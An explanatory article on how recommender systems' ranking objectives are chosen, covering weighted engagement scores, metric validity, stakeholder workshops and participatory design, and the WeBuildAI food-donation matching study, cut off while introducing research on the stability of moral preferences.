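# Setting Recommender Objectives with Stakeholders and Juries

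## How a recommender's objective is set and why it is disputed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user from a large pool. Social networks use recommenders to arrange posts, news sites to arrange articles, and streaming services and shops to suggest songs, films and products. The software scores each item and shows the highest-scoring ones first. Its *objective* is the quantity that its builders design or tune it to increase.

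People disagree about what the objective should reward, partly because it affects so many of them. Listeners on a music service want songs they will enjoy, while musicians without a following need the service to recommend them to listeners. Some of the people affected don't use the recommender at all. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving directions that create congestion in otherwise calm neighbourhoods. Anyone whose interests a recommender affects is usually called a *stakeholder*, which includes creators, workers and non-users as well as users.

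### From predictions to a score

Most large recommenders share a basic design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by people from Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC and universities, describes it in simplified form. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then narrows the pool from as many as billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. To rank these, machine-learning models predict how the user would respond to each one, such as the chance of a like, comment or share, and a formula combines the predictions into a single score per item. Many systems then adjust the ranked list, for example to stop one topic from filling the screen.

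In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will respond to this item in a particular way, and each w is the weight for that response. The models estimate the p's from data, while the w's depend on what the people running the system want from it. Real formulas often add other signals, such as the credibility of the source.

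A recommender might predict three responses to each of two posts: a like, a comment, and a "yes" if a survey asked the user whether the post was worth their time.

| | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score, weights 1, 10, 0 | Score, weights 1, 10, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 0 for the survey answer, post A scores well above post B because people will probably argue under it. Raising the survey weight to 1.5 puts post B ahead. The posts tie when the survey weight, w, is 1.125, where 0.60 + 0.20w = 0.15 + 0.60w. The six predictions don't change. Even if they were perfectly accurate, someone would still have to decide whether to set the survey weight above or below 1.125, a choice that can't be made from data.

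Engineers can compute weights, but only after someone chooses a target. Stray and colleagues describe a 2020 method from Milli and colleagues that treated Twitter users' rare clicks on "see less often" as the true sign of a bad recommendation, and used them to infer how much likes, shares and other actions should count. Another technique, Bayesian optimization, runs experiments to find the weights that do best on some longer-term measure. In both cases, a person still makes a value judgment when choosing the sign or the measure.

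The social network X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually public example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) finds that, in the code X published in 2025, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the post's score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study, reports weights from an earlier release: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. X had published no weight for quote posts, so the researchers chose 2.0.

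In August 2026 X released much more of its code, including the parameters that weigh different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, with a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other. The ordinary reply weight had therefore fallen from 27 times the like weight to 10 times, but the prediction models also changed, so the two ratios are hard to compare directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently.

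Weights are easy to misread because they multiply predicted probabilities. In the new code, copying a post's link has 40 times the weight of a like, and Antipov (2026) presented that ratio as a statement of value in the headline *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"). But people copy links far less often than they tap "like". If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds only 0.02. JOPR points out that X's weights partly correct for how rare each action is. A weight therefore combines a judgment about what matters with a technical correction, and anyone who asks the public how much a comment should count has to separate the two.

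After computing the weighted sum, X adjusts some scores. It multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and it reduces an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score. Both rules affect how attention is divided among creators, but neither is in the list of weights.

### What a recommender can measure

A formula can only reward what the system can observe. A *metric* is a defined procedure that turns observations into a number, such as an average survey score or the share of items from small publishers. Most of what people care about getting from a recommender, like being well informed or feeling better after an hour online, cannot be measured directly. A metric that stands in for one of these is a *proxy*.

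Stray and colleagues identify three sources of data for such metrics: behaviour, surveys and annotation.

Behavioural data is by far the most plentiful kind. Clicks, comments, shares and watch time, which the field calls *engagement*, accumulate as people use the platform. Companies use engagement because they expect it to correlate with value to the user, the company or another stakeholder. It often does, but the correlation can be weak. For example, if older people read more slowly, a metric based on time spent on a page will overstate their satisfaction.

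Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that measured the gap more directly. Researchers surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, then compared the feed of accounts each person had chosen to follow with the feed that X's algorithm selected. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them, and users were also more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for stated values, but weaker evidence about what a feed should show, since people may have reason to read things they dislike. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, opposes feeds that show people only what they agree with.

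Platforms can survey users about value directly. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks how satisfied people were with past recommendations. But a platform can survey only a tiny fraction of its users, so companies train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict what everyone else would say. This is how a "worth my time" column like the one in the table can include users who were never surveyed. These predictions are also proxies, and they can diverge from real answers. Real answers, in turn, vary with the wording of the question and with what respondents think will sound good.

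Annotation means people label items according to instructions. Paid raters do most of it, though users contribute when they flag a post. Sweden's public broadcaster has its own editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. Labels can capture qualities that clicks don't reveal, but they are expensive, often inconsistent, and depend on who does the labelling.

### Who decides now

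Companies mostly settle these questions internally. In 2021, Stray and colleagues reviewed public accounts of changes to large recommenders and found a common sequence of three phases, which they called identification, operationalization and adjustment.

Clickbait illustrates the process. Early recommenders ranked items by the chance of a click, which favoured sensational headlines. In the identification phase, designers noticed that headlines were misleading users and adopted the concept of "clickbait" to describe the problem. In the operationalization phase, human raters labelled examples, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels to detect clickbait. In the adjustment phase, the company used the classifier to change what people saw. It could add the new measure to the model's training objective, favour product changes that improved the measure, or lower clickbait in the ranking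 directly. Facebook's turn towards "meaningful social interactions" in 2017–2018 is another of the paper's cases.

Stray and colleagues grant that this approach has worked for a variety of problems. They object that it is reactive, because designers address problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and one fix can cause another problem. For example, switching from clicks to time spent reduces clickbait but may increase addiction. Their more serious complaint is that the process starts with whatever designers happen to notice, so it favours issues that affect designers and their social circles, and it "privileges the system designers' moral and ethical views". Users and other stakeholders have seldom taken part.

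That complaint is based on how the process is organized. The paper does not measure how far designers' views differ from those of users, and companies publish little about how they make such decisions. The complaint is still plausible. In the 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues describe a hypothetical news platform that makes its recommendations more politically diverse and then sees engagement fall. The company's staff negotiate over whether the added diversity justifies the lost engagement, and readers and publishers take no part.

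### Three different disagreements

Arguments about recommenders tend to run together three questions that need different kinds of answer.

One dispute is over which values should count at all. The June 2024 journal version of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, gives an unranked list of 31 candidates, from usefulness and privacy to tradition and environmental sustainability. They built the list from earlier compilations and a workshop of about 40 people, so its contents depend partly on who took part. Of the 29 participants who described themselves in a survey beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The organizers expected this bias and added values from African philosophy, feminist ethics and other traditions to offset it.

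People who agree on a value can still define it differently, and each definition produces a different metric and eventually a different feed. "Diversity" in a news feed might mean a spread of topics, a balance of left and right, or attention to marginalized communities. The 2022 synthesis tries out a narrower idea, constructive disagreement, and turns it into a question for raters about whether a set of articles offers constructive contributions from several perspectives. Spotify has defined a fair playlist as one with artists at different levels of popularity.

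People also disagree about how much of one value to give up for another. Free expression conflicts with safety, and privacy conflicts with usefulness, because a service that guesses a user's illness intrudes on their privacy but might be able to help. Groups compete as well, since a slot given to an unknown musician can't go to a star. Two people could agree that time well spent matters and that the survey question captures it, but if one wants a weight of 1 and the other 1.5, they want posts A and B in opposite orders. Better measurement can help clarify what a value means, by showing that a proxy fails to track what people had in mind, but it helps much less with a dispute about weights.

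One option is to let each user choose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that takes its weights from the user's own answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. This seems right for matters of personal taste, and it avoids imposing one answer on everybody. But most recommender controls never attract more than a few percent of users, so the default still applies to nearly everyone. Even if everyone used the controls, they would leave out people affected by what others are recommended, such as the musician who needs an audience and the resident of the congested street, so some choices have to be made for many people at once.

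### Two ways of asking the people affected

In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues listed the lack of any widely agreed process for such choices as the first open problem. They named two families of methods that might help, multi-stakeholder metric construction and user juries, but judged that both "are not well developed". In the 2024 version, they repeated this judgment almost word for word and added that they had not themselves provided a process for eliciting stakeholders' views and resolving trade-offs.

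In *multi-stakeholder metric construction*, several affected groups help define what a recommender measures and how the measures are weighed. The method turns their judgments about which outcomes matter and how to compare them into a metric or a complete ranking rule. In the best-known case, donors, volunteer drivers, food charities and the staff of a non-profit helped build a system that matches surplus food with people who need it.

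A *user jury* is a small panel of platform users who give verdicts on particular items or cases, with or without discussion, as in the "digital juries" that researchers have proposed for content moderation. In a *citizens' assembly*, members of the public chosen by lottery study a broader issue, deliberate, and then recommend policies.

Some of these outputs need more work than others before they can be used in the ranking formula. Engineers can put a ranking rule built with stakeholders into the software almost directly. A jury's ruling that one post deserves wide distribution doesn't determine how other posts should be distributed, unless engineers use it as a label to train a model. An assembly might ask for more local news without specifying a weight, so someone at the company would still have to decide whether it should be 0.5 or 5.

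## Turning a value into a measure with the people affected

Before anyone can decide how much weight local news should get in a ranking formula, someone has to define local news and find a way to measure it. For example, a story about a national strike that quotes one nearby nurse may or may not qualify. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for making such choices with the groups they affect. The four stages are to identify the stakeholders, draw out their values and goals, turn those into metrics and, if needed, combine the metrics into one overall evaluation. People can return to an earlier stage, for example when a group that nobody had thought to invite comes up in an interview.

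The procedure came out of a 2024 seminar of recommender researchers, who found little guidance on the subject. It applies to existing recommenders, so a company could complete all four stages without changing its ranking formula. The worked examples are hypothetical but detailed enough to show what happens to a value when it is turned into a number.

### From a musician's hopes to a fraction

The first stage is to list the groups with a stake in a working recommender and find people who can speak for them. On a music service, listeners receive the recommendations and artists provide the songs. Songwriters are "upstream" stakeholders, since they earn royalties when someone else's recording plays, and concert venues are "downstream". The company and third parties such as regulators also have a stake. Burke and colleagues suggest talking to the company first, because it knows most about who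 uses the service, and then asking listeners and artists who else should take part. Recruitment can stop when new interviews reveal no new values or goals.

That stopping rule can fail if the company recruits from its customer mailing list, because the interviews may stop producing new material even though the company hasn't heard from people who quit the service in frustration.

The second stage draws values and goals from interviews, focus groups and surveys. A value is an abstract standard, such as community or monetary reward, and a goal is specific enough to measure. An artist who values both might have the goal of building an audience. Turning values into a goal already loses some of their meaning. The artist may care most about the forty people who come to every concert, but an audience figure counts them the same as anyone else who plays enough tracks. Discussion shapes values as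 well as revealing them, so a survey and a group conversation with the same artists could produce different goals.

In the third stage, goals become metrics. Let A be the artist's existing audience, meaning the users who played the artist's tracks more than some set number of times in the past month. Let n be the number of other users who received a recommendation for one of the artist's songs and listened to the end. The metric is

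m = n / |A|

where |A| is the number of people in the audience. A beginner with 200 regular listeners who reaches 50 new ones scores 0.25. A star with a million regular listeners who reaches 50,000 new ones scores 0.05. The star gained a thousand times as many new listeners and got a fifth of the score. Dividing by audience size makes sense if the question is whether the recommender helps small acts grow, but not if the question is who receives the new listeners. For a musician with no regular listeners at all, |A| is zero and the score doesn't exist, which is awkward because that musician probably needs the recommender most.

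The metric is also a short-term proxy for audience-building, which shows up over years in ticket sales and repeated listening. Someone who finishes one song may never listen to the artist again.

Burke and colleagues want members of each group to check whether the metrics meant to serve them reflect the group's goals and separate good recommendations from bad ones. An artist can do this with the figures 0.25 and 0.05, but other mistakes are harder to catch. In an example about schools, the text describes the share of a student's interactions that consist of accepting a recommendation, but the printed formula divides all interactions by accepted recommendations. A student who accepts 20 recommendations in 100 interactions would score 5 instead of 0.2, and accepting more would lower the score. The error is only in an illustration, but a teacher who approved the verbal description would have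 no reason to suspect it. Even the correct formula would need care, because diligent students might accept more recommendations and also earn better grades for other reasons.

Designers can sometimes use an existing metric instead of inventing one, which saves effort and makes results easier to compare. IEEE 7010, a 2020 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists well-being indicators in areas such as health, community and work, many of them from established surveys. But a person's answer to a general question about life satisfaction depends on far more than the recommendations they get, so a change to the recommender might barely affect it.

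The third stage produces a score for each metric, which is sometimes enough. The optional fourth stage combines these scores into a single verdict on which version of the system is better. People can set weights, require a minimum score on some metrics, or train a model on experts' comparisons of whole sets of scores; stakeholders could also vote. Each method can hide who gains and who loses. In one simulation that Burke and colleagues describe, a shop recommends only items above a certain predicted rating and picks the most profitable cut-off, 4.5. A higher cut-off leaves too few profitable items, and a lower one drives customers away. Customers' preferences count here only as far as they affect profit.

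### What three projects produced

Three projects have carried out parts of this construction with real participants. None has reported putting a resulting metric into a running recommender.

The earliest study dealt with fairness to providers. Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024), in *Recommend Me?*, held four online focus groups with six content creators and seven dating-app users, whose profiles are the "items" the apps recommend. In each 90-minute session, participants described unfair treatment, wrote fairness goals and definitions, and then designed a metric. They had to specify what data the metric needed, which groups to compare and what score would be fair enough.

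The creators mostly wanted more people to see their work. One proposed that average exposure should differ by no more than 5% between demographic groups, and another wanted to measure how much of a feed comes from accounts with few followers. Dating-app users often complained that the apps showed their profiles to people they had tried to exclude, and some received hateful messages as a result. One suggested that a profile should reach at least 50–60% of the people its owner wants to meet. Both groups asked for equal exposure, but a metric that rewarded total views would have suited many creators and harmed some dating-app users.

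Participants discussed thresholds but weren't comfortable with them. One asked how anyone would choose such arbitrary numbers, and worried that developers would stop caring about unfairness once they had hit the target. Most participants were also unsure how the recommenders worked, which made it hard to tell whether a bad result was unfair. The sample was small, mostly white and mostly female, so the findings are a first list of concerns rather than a representative account of what providers want.

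For *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) worked with Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates and divided them into five groups of five. The experts included archivists, software developers, historians and publishers. Each group met for an hour in March 2025. The researchers used provocative statements to draw out disagreement, such as that nobody needs to know why the system recommends a document as long as it is relevant.

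The groups largely rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter. One participant said that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be ideal for a research project. The groups disagreed about whether to represent all collections equally or to highlight the best documents. The researchers derived eight "metric directions" from the transcripts, two for each of four phases of scholarly work. One direction, research integration, would track whether recommended documents end up in publications and teaching materials, which could take years.

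Another direction, collection representation, would compare recommendations with the make-up of the archive, to correct for old decisions about what to digitize. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If an archive's fair share of recommendations equals its share of the charters already online, those old decisions become the standard. If every archive gets an equal share, a tiny collection is recommended as often as a huge one. The paper doesn't give a formula that would settle this. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues say that someone still has to implement the metrics and test them with users, and that their sample had too few non-experts.

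HERMES, a project at the Slovak research institute KInIT, worked with an e-commerce company. Participants rated the 31 values from Stray and colleagues' list on a five-point scale, and each group's top ten informed the scenarios for three-hour workshops. Researchers then translated values into norms, norms into design requirements, and requirements into technical solutions. Kompan's *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* describes this method but doesn't give the number of participants.

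The result was a checklist of 23 items, such as an incognito mode and a way to turn off personalization permanently. Most are features that a system either has or lacks, so they don't measure how well it serves anyone. One item calls for "desired values of novelty and serendipity" but doesn't specify whose desires count or how much novelty is enough. The project assessed two websites from the outside and marked both as meeting this item. Booking.com met six of the 23 items, failed eight and got "N/A" for nine. The Slovak bookseller Martinus met five, failed eleven and got "N/A" for seven. Assessors need inside knowledge of the platform to judge some items, such as whether it profiles people using sensitive information.

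KInIT's summary of findings, *Project HERMES*, reports that business staff emphasized organizational goals, while outside stakeholders cared more about well-being and harm to society. Developers favoured values they could implement, such as transparency and accuracy. A value's meaning could get lost this way even when everyone is acting in good faith, because the people who write the metrics lean towards what they know how to measure.

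### Two feeds and two kinds of diversity

Two hypothetical news feeds each contain ten stories, and every story leans towards one of two political sides. One simple balance score is the number of stories from the side with fewer stories, divided by five, so an even split scores 1. A second score is the share of stories by minority voices.

| | Political split | Stories by minority voices | Balance score | Minority-voice score |
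|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed X | 5 to 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Feed Y | 8 to 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Feed X is more diverse by the first score and feed Y by the second. Averaging the two scores, which might look like a neutral compromise, favours feed X by 0.50 to 0.40. But that result depends on the formula for balance, a choice that seems purely technical. Shannon entropy, another common measure of evenness, also gives an even split a score of 1 but gives an 8-to-2 split about 0.72. If the engineers use entropy for balance and still weight both scores equally, feed Y wins by 0.56 to 0.50.

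In 2019, Natali Helberger, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, traced ideas of diversity like these to rival theories of democracy. In liberal theories, a news recommender should help people follow their own interests. In participatory theories, it should give citizens the range of perspectives they need to take part in public life. In deliberative theories, it should help opposing sides meet on equal terms, and in critical theories, it should give more room to people whom the mainstream leaves out.

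In 2021 Sanne Vrijenhoek, Helberger and others derived metrics from these theories. One of them, representation, compares the viewpoints in a set of recommendations with a target that depends on the theory. The target is viewpoints in proportion to their share of society under the participatory model, equal shares under the deliberative model, and more weight for minority views under the critical model. A separate metric, alternative voices, measures the presence of people from marginalized groups. Feed X meets the deliberative target exactly. If the public is also split 8 to 2, feed Y meets the participatory target, and its four stories by minority voices also suit the critical model. Anyone who chooses a diversity metric therefore takes a position, knowingly or not, on what news is for.

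Formulas are a poor way to present that choice to most people. Harbers, Hajri and Stembert worked with a Dutch public media organization and turned a framework of diversity into four prototype recommenders, each balancing diversity and personalization differently. They showed the prototypes to staff with different kinds of expertise so they could see what a definition would do in practice before arguing for it.

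### Testing a measure

Once a group has settled on a definition, it can test whether a metric matches it. The standard tests come from psychology and political science, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought several of these tests into the study of algorithms. For example, engineers might turn the content creator's proposal about demographic groups into the following metric. For each creator, they calculate the share of followers who see a typical post. They then average these shares within each group and call the system fair if no two averages differ by more than 5 percentage points.

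A measure has *face validity* if its results look plausible. To check this, creators could look at imaginary platforms that pass and fail, including one that shows everybody's posts to only 1% of their followers. That platform passes perfectly, but creators who complained about suppression would probably object to it at once. Anyone can do this check, but it is subjective. A checklist for social measures in *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) gives only partial credit for looking over selected examples, and full credit for a structured expert review or a pilot with experts. By that standard, general approval at the end of a workshop would be weak evidence.

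*Content validity* means that the metric covers the whole concept. The creator who proposed this metric also wanted platforms to explain why they remove posts, which the metric doesn't cover. Averages can also hide unequal reach within a group. In one group, ten creators might each reach 10% of their followers, while in another, one creator might reach 91% and the other nine 1% each. The system would pass because both averages are 10%.

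A metric has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing. To check a metric of fair exposure, researchers could survey creators about whether their exposure feels fair, or publish identical posts from accounts that appear to belong to different groups. If the results disagree sharply with the metric, at least one of the measures is flawed. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures are independent. KInIT examined five publications on recommenders with several objectives and found that shared code had carried errors from one to the next, so matching results gave false reassurance.

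*Discriminant validity* requires the metric to differ from measures of other things. If one group's members have fewer followers, a gap in exposure might only reflect an advantage for large accounts. Comparing accounts of similar size would help separate that advantage from unfairness between groups. But if the group has fewer followers because of past discrimination, the comparison would hide part of the unfairness that the creators wanted to measure.

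A measure has *reliability* if repeated measurements of the same thing give similar results. If one creator in a group of ten has a good week and goes from reaching 10% of followers to reaching 90%, the group's average rises by 8 points, and that alone makes the system fail. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) raises the same problem for popularity metrics. Recommendation lists and user histories are often short, so adding or removing one very popular item can change the score.

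When a metric relies on human labels, its reliability also depends on whether raters agree. Some creators wanted exposure to depend on content quality, which someone would have to judge. If two raters each call 90% of posts good, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The raw 90% figure therefore makes the labels look much more reliable than they are.

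*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about generative AI, adds the consequences of measuring to the list of tests. The exposure metric would require the platform to know each creator's race or gender identity. Some creators may not want to disclose that, even to a company that promises to treat them more fairly.

### What testing cannot settle

Suppose the balance score and the minority-voice score both pass every test. Raters agree on the labels, the results are stable, and each score matches other measures of balance or minority presence. The two scores still rank feeds X and Y in opposite orders.

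Wallach and colleagues separate the steps between an idea and a number. People narrow a broad concept like diversity to an explicit definition, then build instruments, such as rating instructions and formulas, to measure it. Arguments about the definition are conceptual, while arguments about whether the instruments fit it are operational. Most validation checks only that fit. A test of convergent validity, for example, requires a measure of diversity that everyone already trusts, but each side in a dispute over the definition would choose its own.

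The tests can still reveal a dispute about what a concept means. If engineers write a definition of demeaning language, people with disabilities may point out that it leaves out being called "inspirational". This criticism is useful, and often everyone will accept it. But when two members of the same group disagree, the test shows the disagreement without resolving it.

In one of Smith and colleagues' focus groups, an artist thought Instagram should ban AI-generated images, which they saw as theft from people like their own friends. Another participant made AI-generated art and thought suppressing it would be unfair. Even a perfectly accurate count of exposure wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about whether those images deserve any exposure at all.

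Jacobs and Wallach call such concepts *essentially contested*, meaning that they have several, sometimes conflicting, theoretical understandings. Some research traditions require researchers to settle on one understanding before measuring anything. *Measurement and Fairness* takes the more practical view that people need to measure contested concepts anyway, including fairness. This seems right, provided that the number comes with its definition. "Diversity rose by 10%" is misleading if readers don't know which kind of diversity rose. A platform could report both scores for feeds X and Y.

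A ranking formula has to put one item above another, so it can't leave the question open. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, broke broad values into specific criteria and found that some of the criteria were mutually exclusive. They concluded that people with different standpoints have to negotiate. Negotiating over a written definition is easier than negotiating over software, because people who couldn't audit a classifier can still object to the wording of a definition. This is one reason Wallach and colleagues want the definition in writing before anyone builds an instrument.

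### Sharing authority over the design

In the three projects, researchers or developers kept control of what happened after the workshops. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recommending With, Not For* that, at least for recommenders meant to do social good, users, creators and other affected people should instead be co-designers with real decision-making authority.

Participation can range from consultation to co-production. In consultation, designers ask people for opinions. Further along the spectrum, people contribute to decisions and then begin to guide the process. In co-production, they have an equal say in the goals and the outcome, including whether test results justify launching the system. Participants would help decide which data the recommender uses, what it optimizes and how to monitor it after launch. They would also join early enough to conclude that nobody needs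 a recommender. The idea comes from Scandinavian projects that gave workers and their unions influence over workplace technology.

The main argument for involving the people affected is that even careful research on users leaves gaps, which designers will fill with their own views if they choose the objective alone. Stray and colleagues make a similar complaint. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of tools that help teachers find factual reading for their pupils. Interviews showed that ordinary search engines often led teachers to paywalled material and couldn't reliably find texts at the right reading level. A company could learn that much by consulting teachers. But teachers also know what makes a text useful in a particular lesson, so they should help set the machine-learning objectives as well as the screen layout.

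The case is strongest for choices about goals and definitions, where engineers have no special expertise. It is weaker for checking whether a formula does what everyone intended. Ekstrand and colleagues accept this, and don't want designers merely to record other people's plans. Participants may also want something that harms people who aren't taking part, so it matters more who the participants are when they have more authority. Smith and colleagues note that a dating app that follows every user's stated preferences may amplify racial discrimination, although several of their participants thought it unfair for an app to ignore those preferences.

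Sharing authority also takes time. The provider study took less than 20 hours of participants' time and paid them $390 in total, and the archive study took 25 hours of discussion. If the same 13 providers met for 90 minutes every month, they would spend 234 hours a year in meetings, not counting training or preparation. Ekstrand and colleagues call for continued involvement from the first definition of the problem to regular reviews after launch, but they offer no cost estimates.

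Participants' lack of expertise may be the harder problem. Recommender metrics are statistical, and even experienced designers can struggle to interpret them. Participants can say whether they like their own recommendations, but no single list shows whether creators as a group get equal opportunities. Participants would depend on the company's staff to explain the evidence, which would give some of the power back to the company. Ekstrand and colleagues say the field needs new evaluation methods for non-experts.

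Companies also have reasons to resist, since their recommenders have to support sales or advertising and an objective that users prefer may earn less. Burke and colleagues cite earlier research in which industry practitioners had little freedom to consult stakeholders broadly, even when they thought it would be valuable. For these reasons, Ekstrand and colleagues expect participatory design to begin with small systems built for a well-defined purpose. For instance, an artists' collective that wants to help patrons find its members' work would already be run by some of the people affected.

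## Building a ranking rule from stakeholders' own judgments

The best-known attempt to turn affected people's judgments into a complete ranking rule also took place in a small organization with a clear purpose, the Pittsburgh non-profit 412 Food Rescue. It takes calls from shops and caterers with surplus food, chooses a charity for each donation and asks volunteers to drive the food there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with the people involved to build software that recommends charities (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

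Dispatchers had been choosing charities by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They often picked charities they remembered using recently, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. The staff wanted to spread the food more evenly but weren't sure how much extra driving that would justify. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers time but can pass over the people who need it most.

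The researchers built a separate model of each participant's judgment instead of asking everyone to agree on an answer. For each donation, they used every model to rank the charities and counted the rankings as votes. The 23 participants were donors, charity workers, volunteers and staff, and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions.

### Choosing the factors

The researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews about fair distribution and that had reliable data. These were travel time; the number of people a charity serves; the income, poverty rate and food access of their neighbourhood; the weeks since the charity last received a donation; the donations it received over the past three months; and whether the food was a common type such as bread. They left out each charity's type and address, which might hint at its clients' race, gender or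 age and so prompt biased answers.

Later steps could not give weight to a factor missing from this list. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney, let the factors vary from person to person. Interviewers asked each participant which features of a patient should and shouldn't count, then suggested others one by one. They chose two features the participant considered relevant and wrote a comparison in which one favoured patient A and the other patient B. This method tests people on their own priorities, but a working system would need data on every feature that anyone mentioned.

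### Learning weights from choices

Each participant in Pittsburgh spent an hour using a web application that generated pairs of fictional charities, choosing which charity in each pair should get the donation. They each made 40 to 50 of these *pairwise comparisons* while thinking aloud, and 13 people later made another 50 to 100 to update their models.

To learn from the answers, Lee and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a standard model of choice. It assumes that the value a person sees in an option varies a little from moment to moment, following a bell curve. For person i and charity x, the centre of the curve is

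μᵢ(x) = βᵢᵀx

where x is the list of the charity's factor values and βᵢ is the person's list of weights. The expression βᵢᵀx is a weighted sum like the one that recommenders use to score posts, except that the weights come from a participant's choices instead of from the company's staff. The value is meant to be the benefit to society as the participant sees it, rather than the benefit to the participant.

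If the values of two charities vary independently and by the same amount, σ, the chance that person i picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((βᵢᵀx − βᵢᵀy) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and 1.5 for poverty rate, σ is 1, and both factors run from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for 60 minutes or 60%. Charity A is 15 minutes away in an area with 10% poverty, so it scores −0.25. Charity B is 30 minutes away in an area with 40% poverty and scores 0. The model gives the volunteer a 57% chance of choosing B. If B were also 15 minutes away, the chance would rise to 70%. Training works in the other direction, adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit the choices the person actually made.

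A linear model like this gives each additional client, or each additional minute of driving, the same weight as the one before. Several participants preferred medium-sized charities to both small and large ones, which a single weight for size can't express. When the researchers added squares and higher powers of the factors, the model captured the shape of such preferences better but predicted people's choices slightly worse overall, probably because there were too few answers to estimate so many weights.

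*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way around this limit. A language model receives a person's written explanations, their earlier comparisons and a linear model's prediction for a new pair. It is instructed to follow the linear model when one option leads by a wide margin, but to overrule it when the person's stated principles or a clear pattern in their answers contradict it, especially if the margin is small. This could capture a threshold, or a factor that always comes first. But it is much harder for a participant to check how a language model has interpreted a page of explanations than to look over eight weights and object to one.

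### Two methods, two sets of values

After the first round of comparisons, participants could also write their own rule. They used printed lists to assign points to different levels of each factor, and the charity with the most points would rank first. They then tried the rule on three to five pairs and adjusted it.

Fifteen people each compared the two models of themselves, a learned model and a rule they had written. The researchers labelled the models X and Y, drew both as graphs, and tested them on 50 new pairs. They went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

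This result is weaker evidence for machine learning than it might seem. Many participants had retrained the learned model after writing their rule, so it reflected their more recent thinking. The test also consisted of pairwise choices, the same task the model was trained on.

One charity worker chose his written rule over his learned model, even though the rule matched only 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. The other four who chose their rules mostly objected to something specific the software had learned, such as a steady preference for larger charities.

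The same person could also express different values under the two methods. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured areas with low incomes and high poverty, but when she compared pairs she focused on travel time, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing a rule leads people to think abstractly, which brings out their ideals, while specific cases bring in practical constraints and emotions. One volunteer called rule-writing "robotic", and a charity worker found it easier than comparing pairs because it took the emotion out of the decision.

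The staff member eventually chose her learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. It isn't clear that the learned model captured her real view and her written rule only an aspiration. The written rule may have underrated how hard it is to find a driver for a long trip. But her answers to the pairs may have reflected habits from dispatching, which had produced the pattern the service wanted to change. A platform would face the same choice if users gave civility a high weight in a survey and then preferred the ruder of two posts.

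Using both methods in turn helped some people make up their minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large charities and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. The volunteer could then apply that principle consistently to new pairs.

### When people change their answers

Both methods assume that people have fairly stable judgments. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82.

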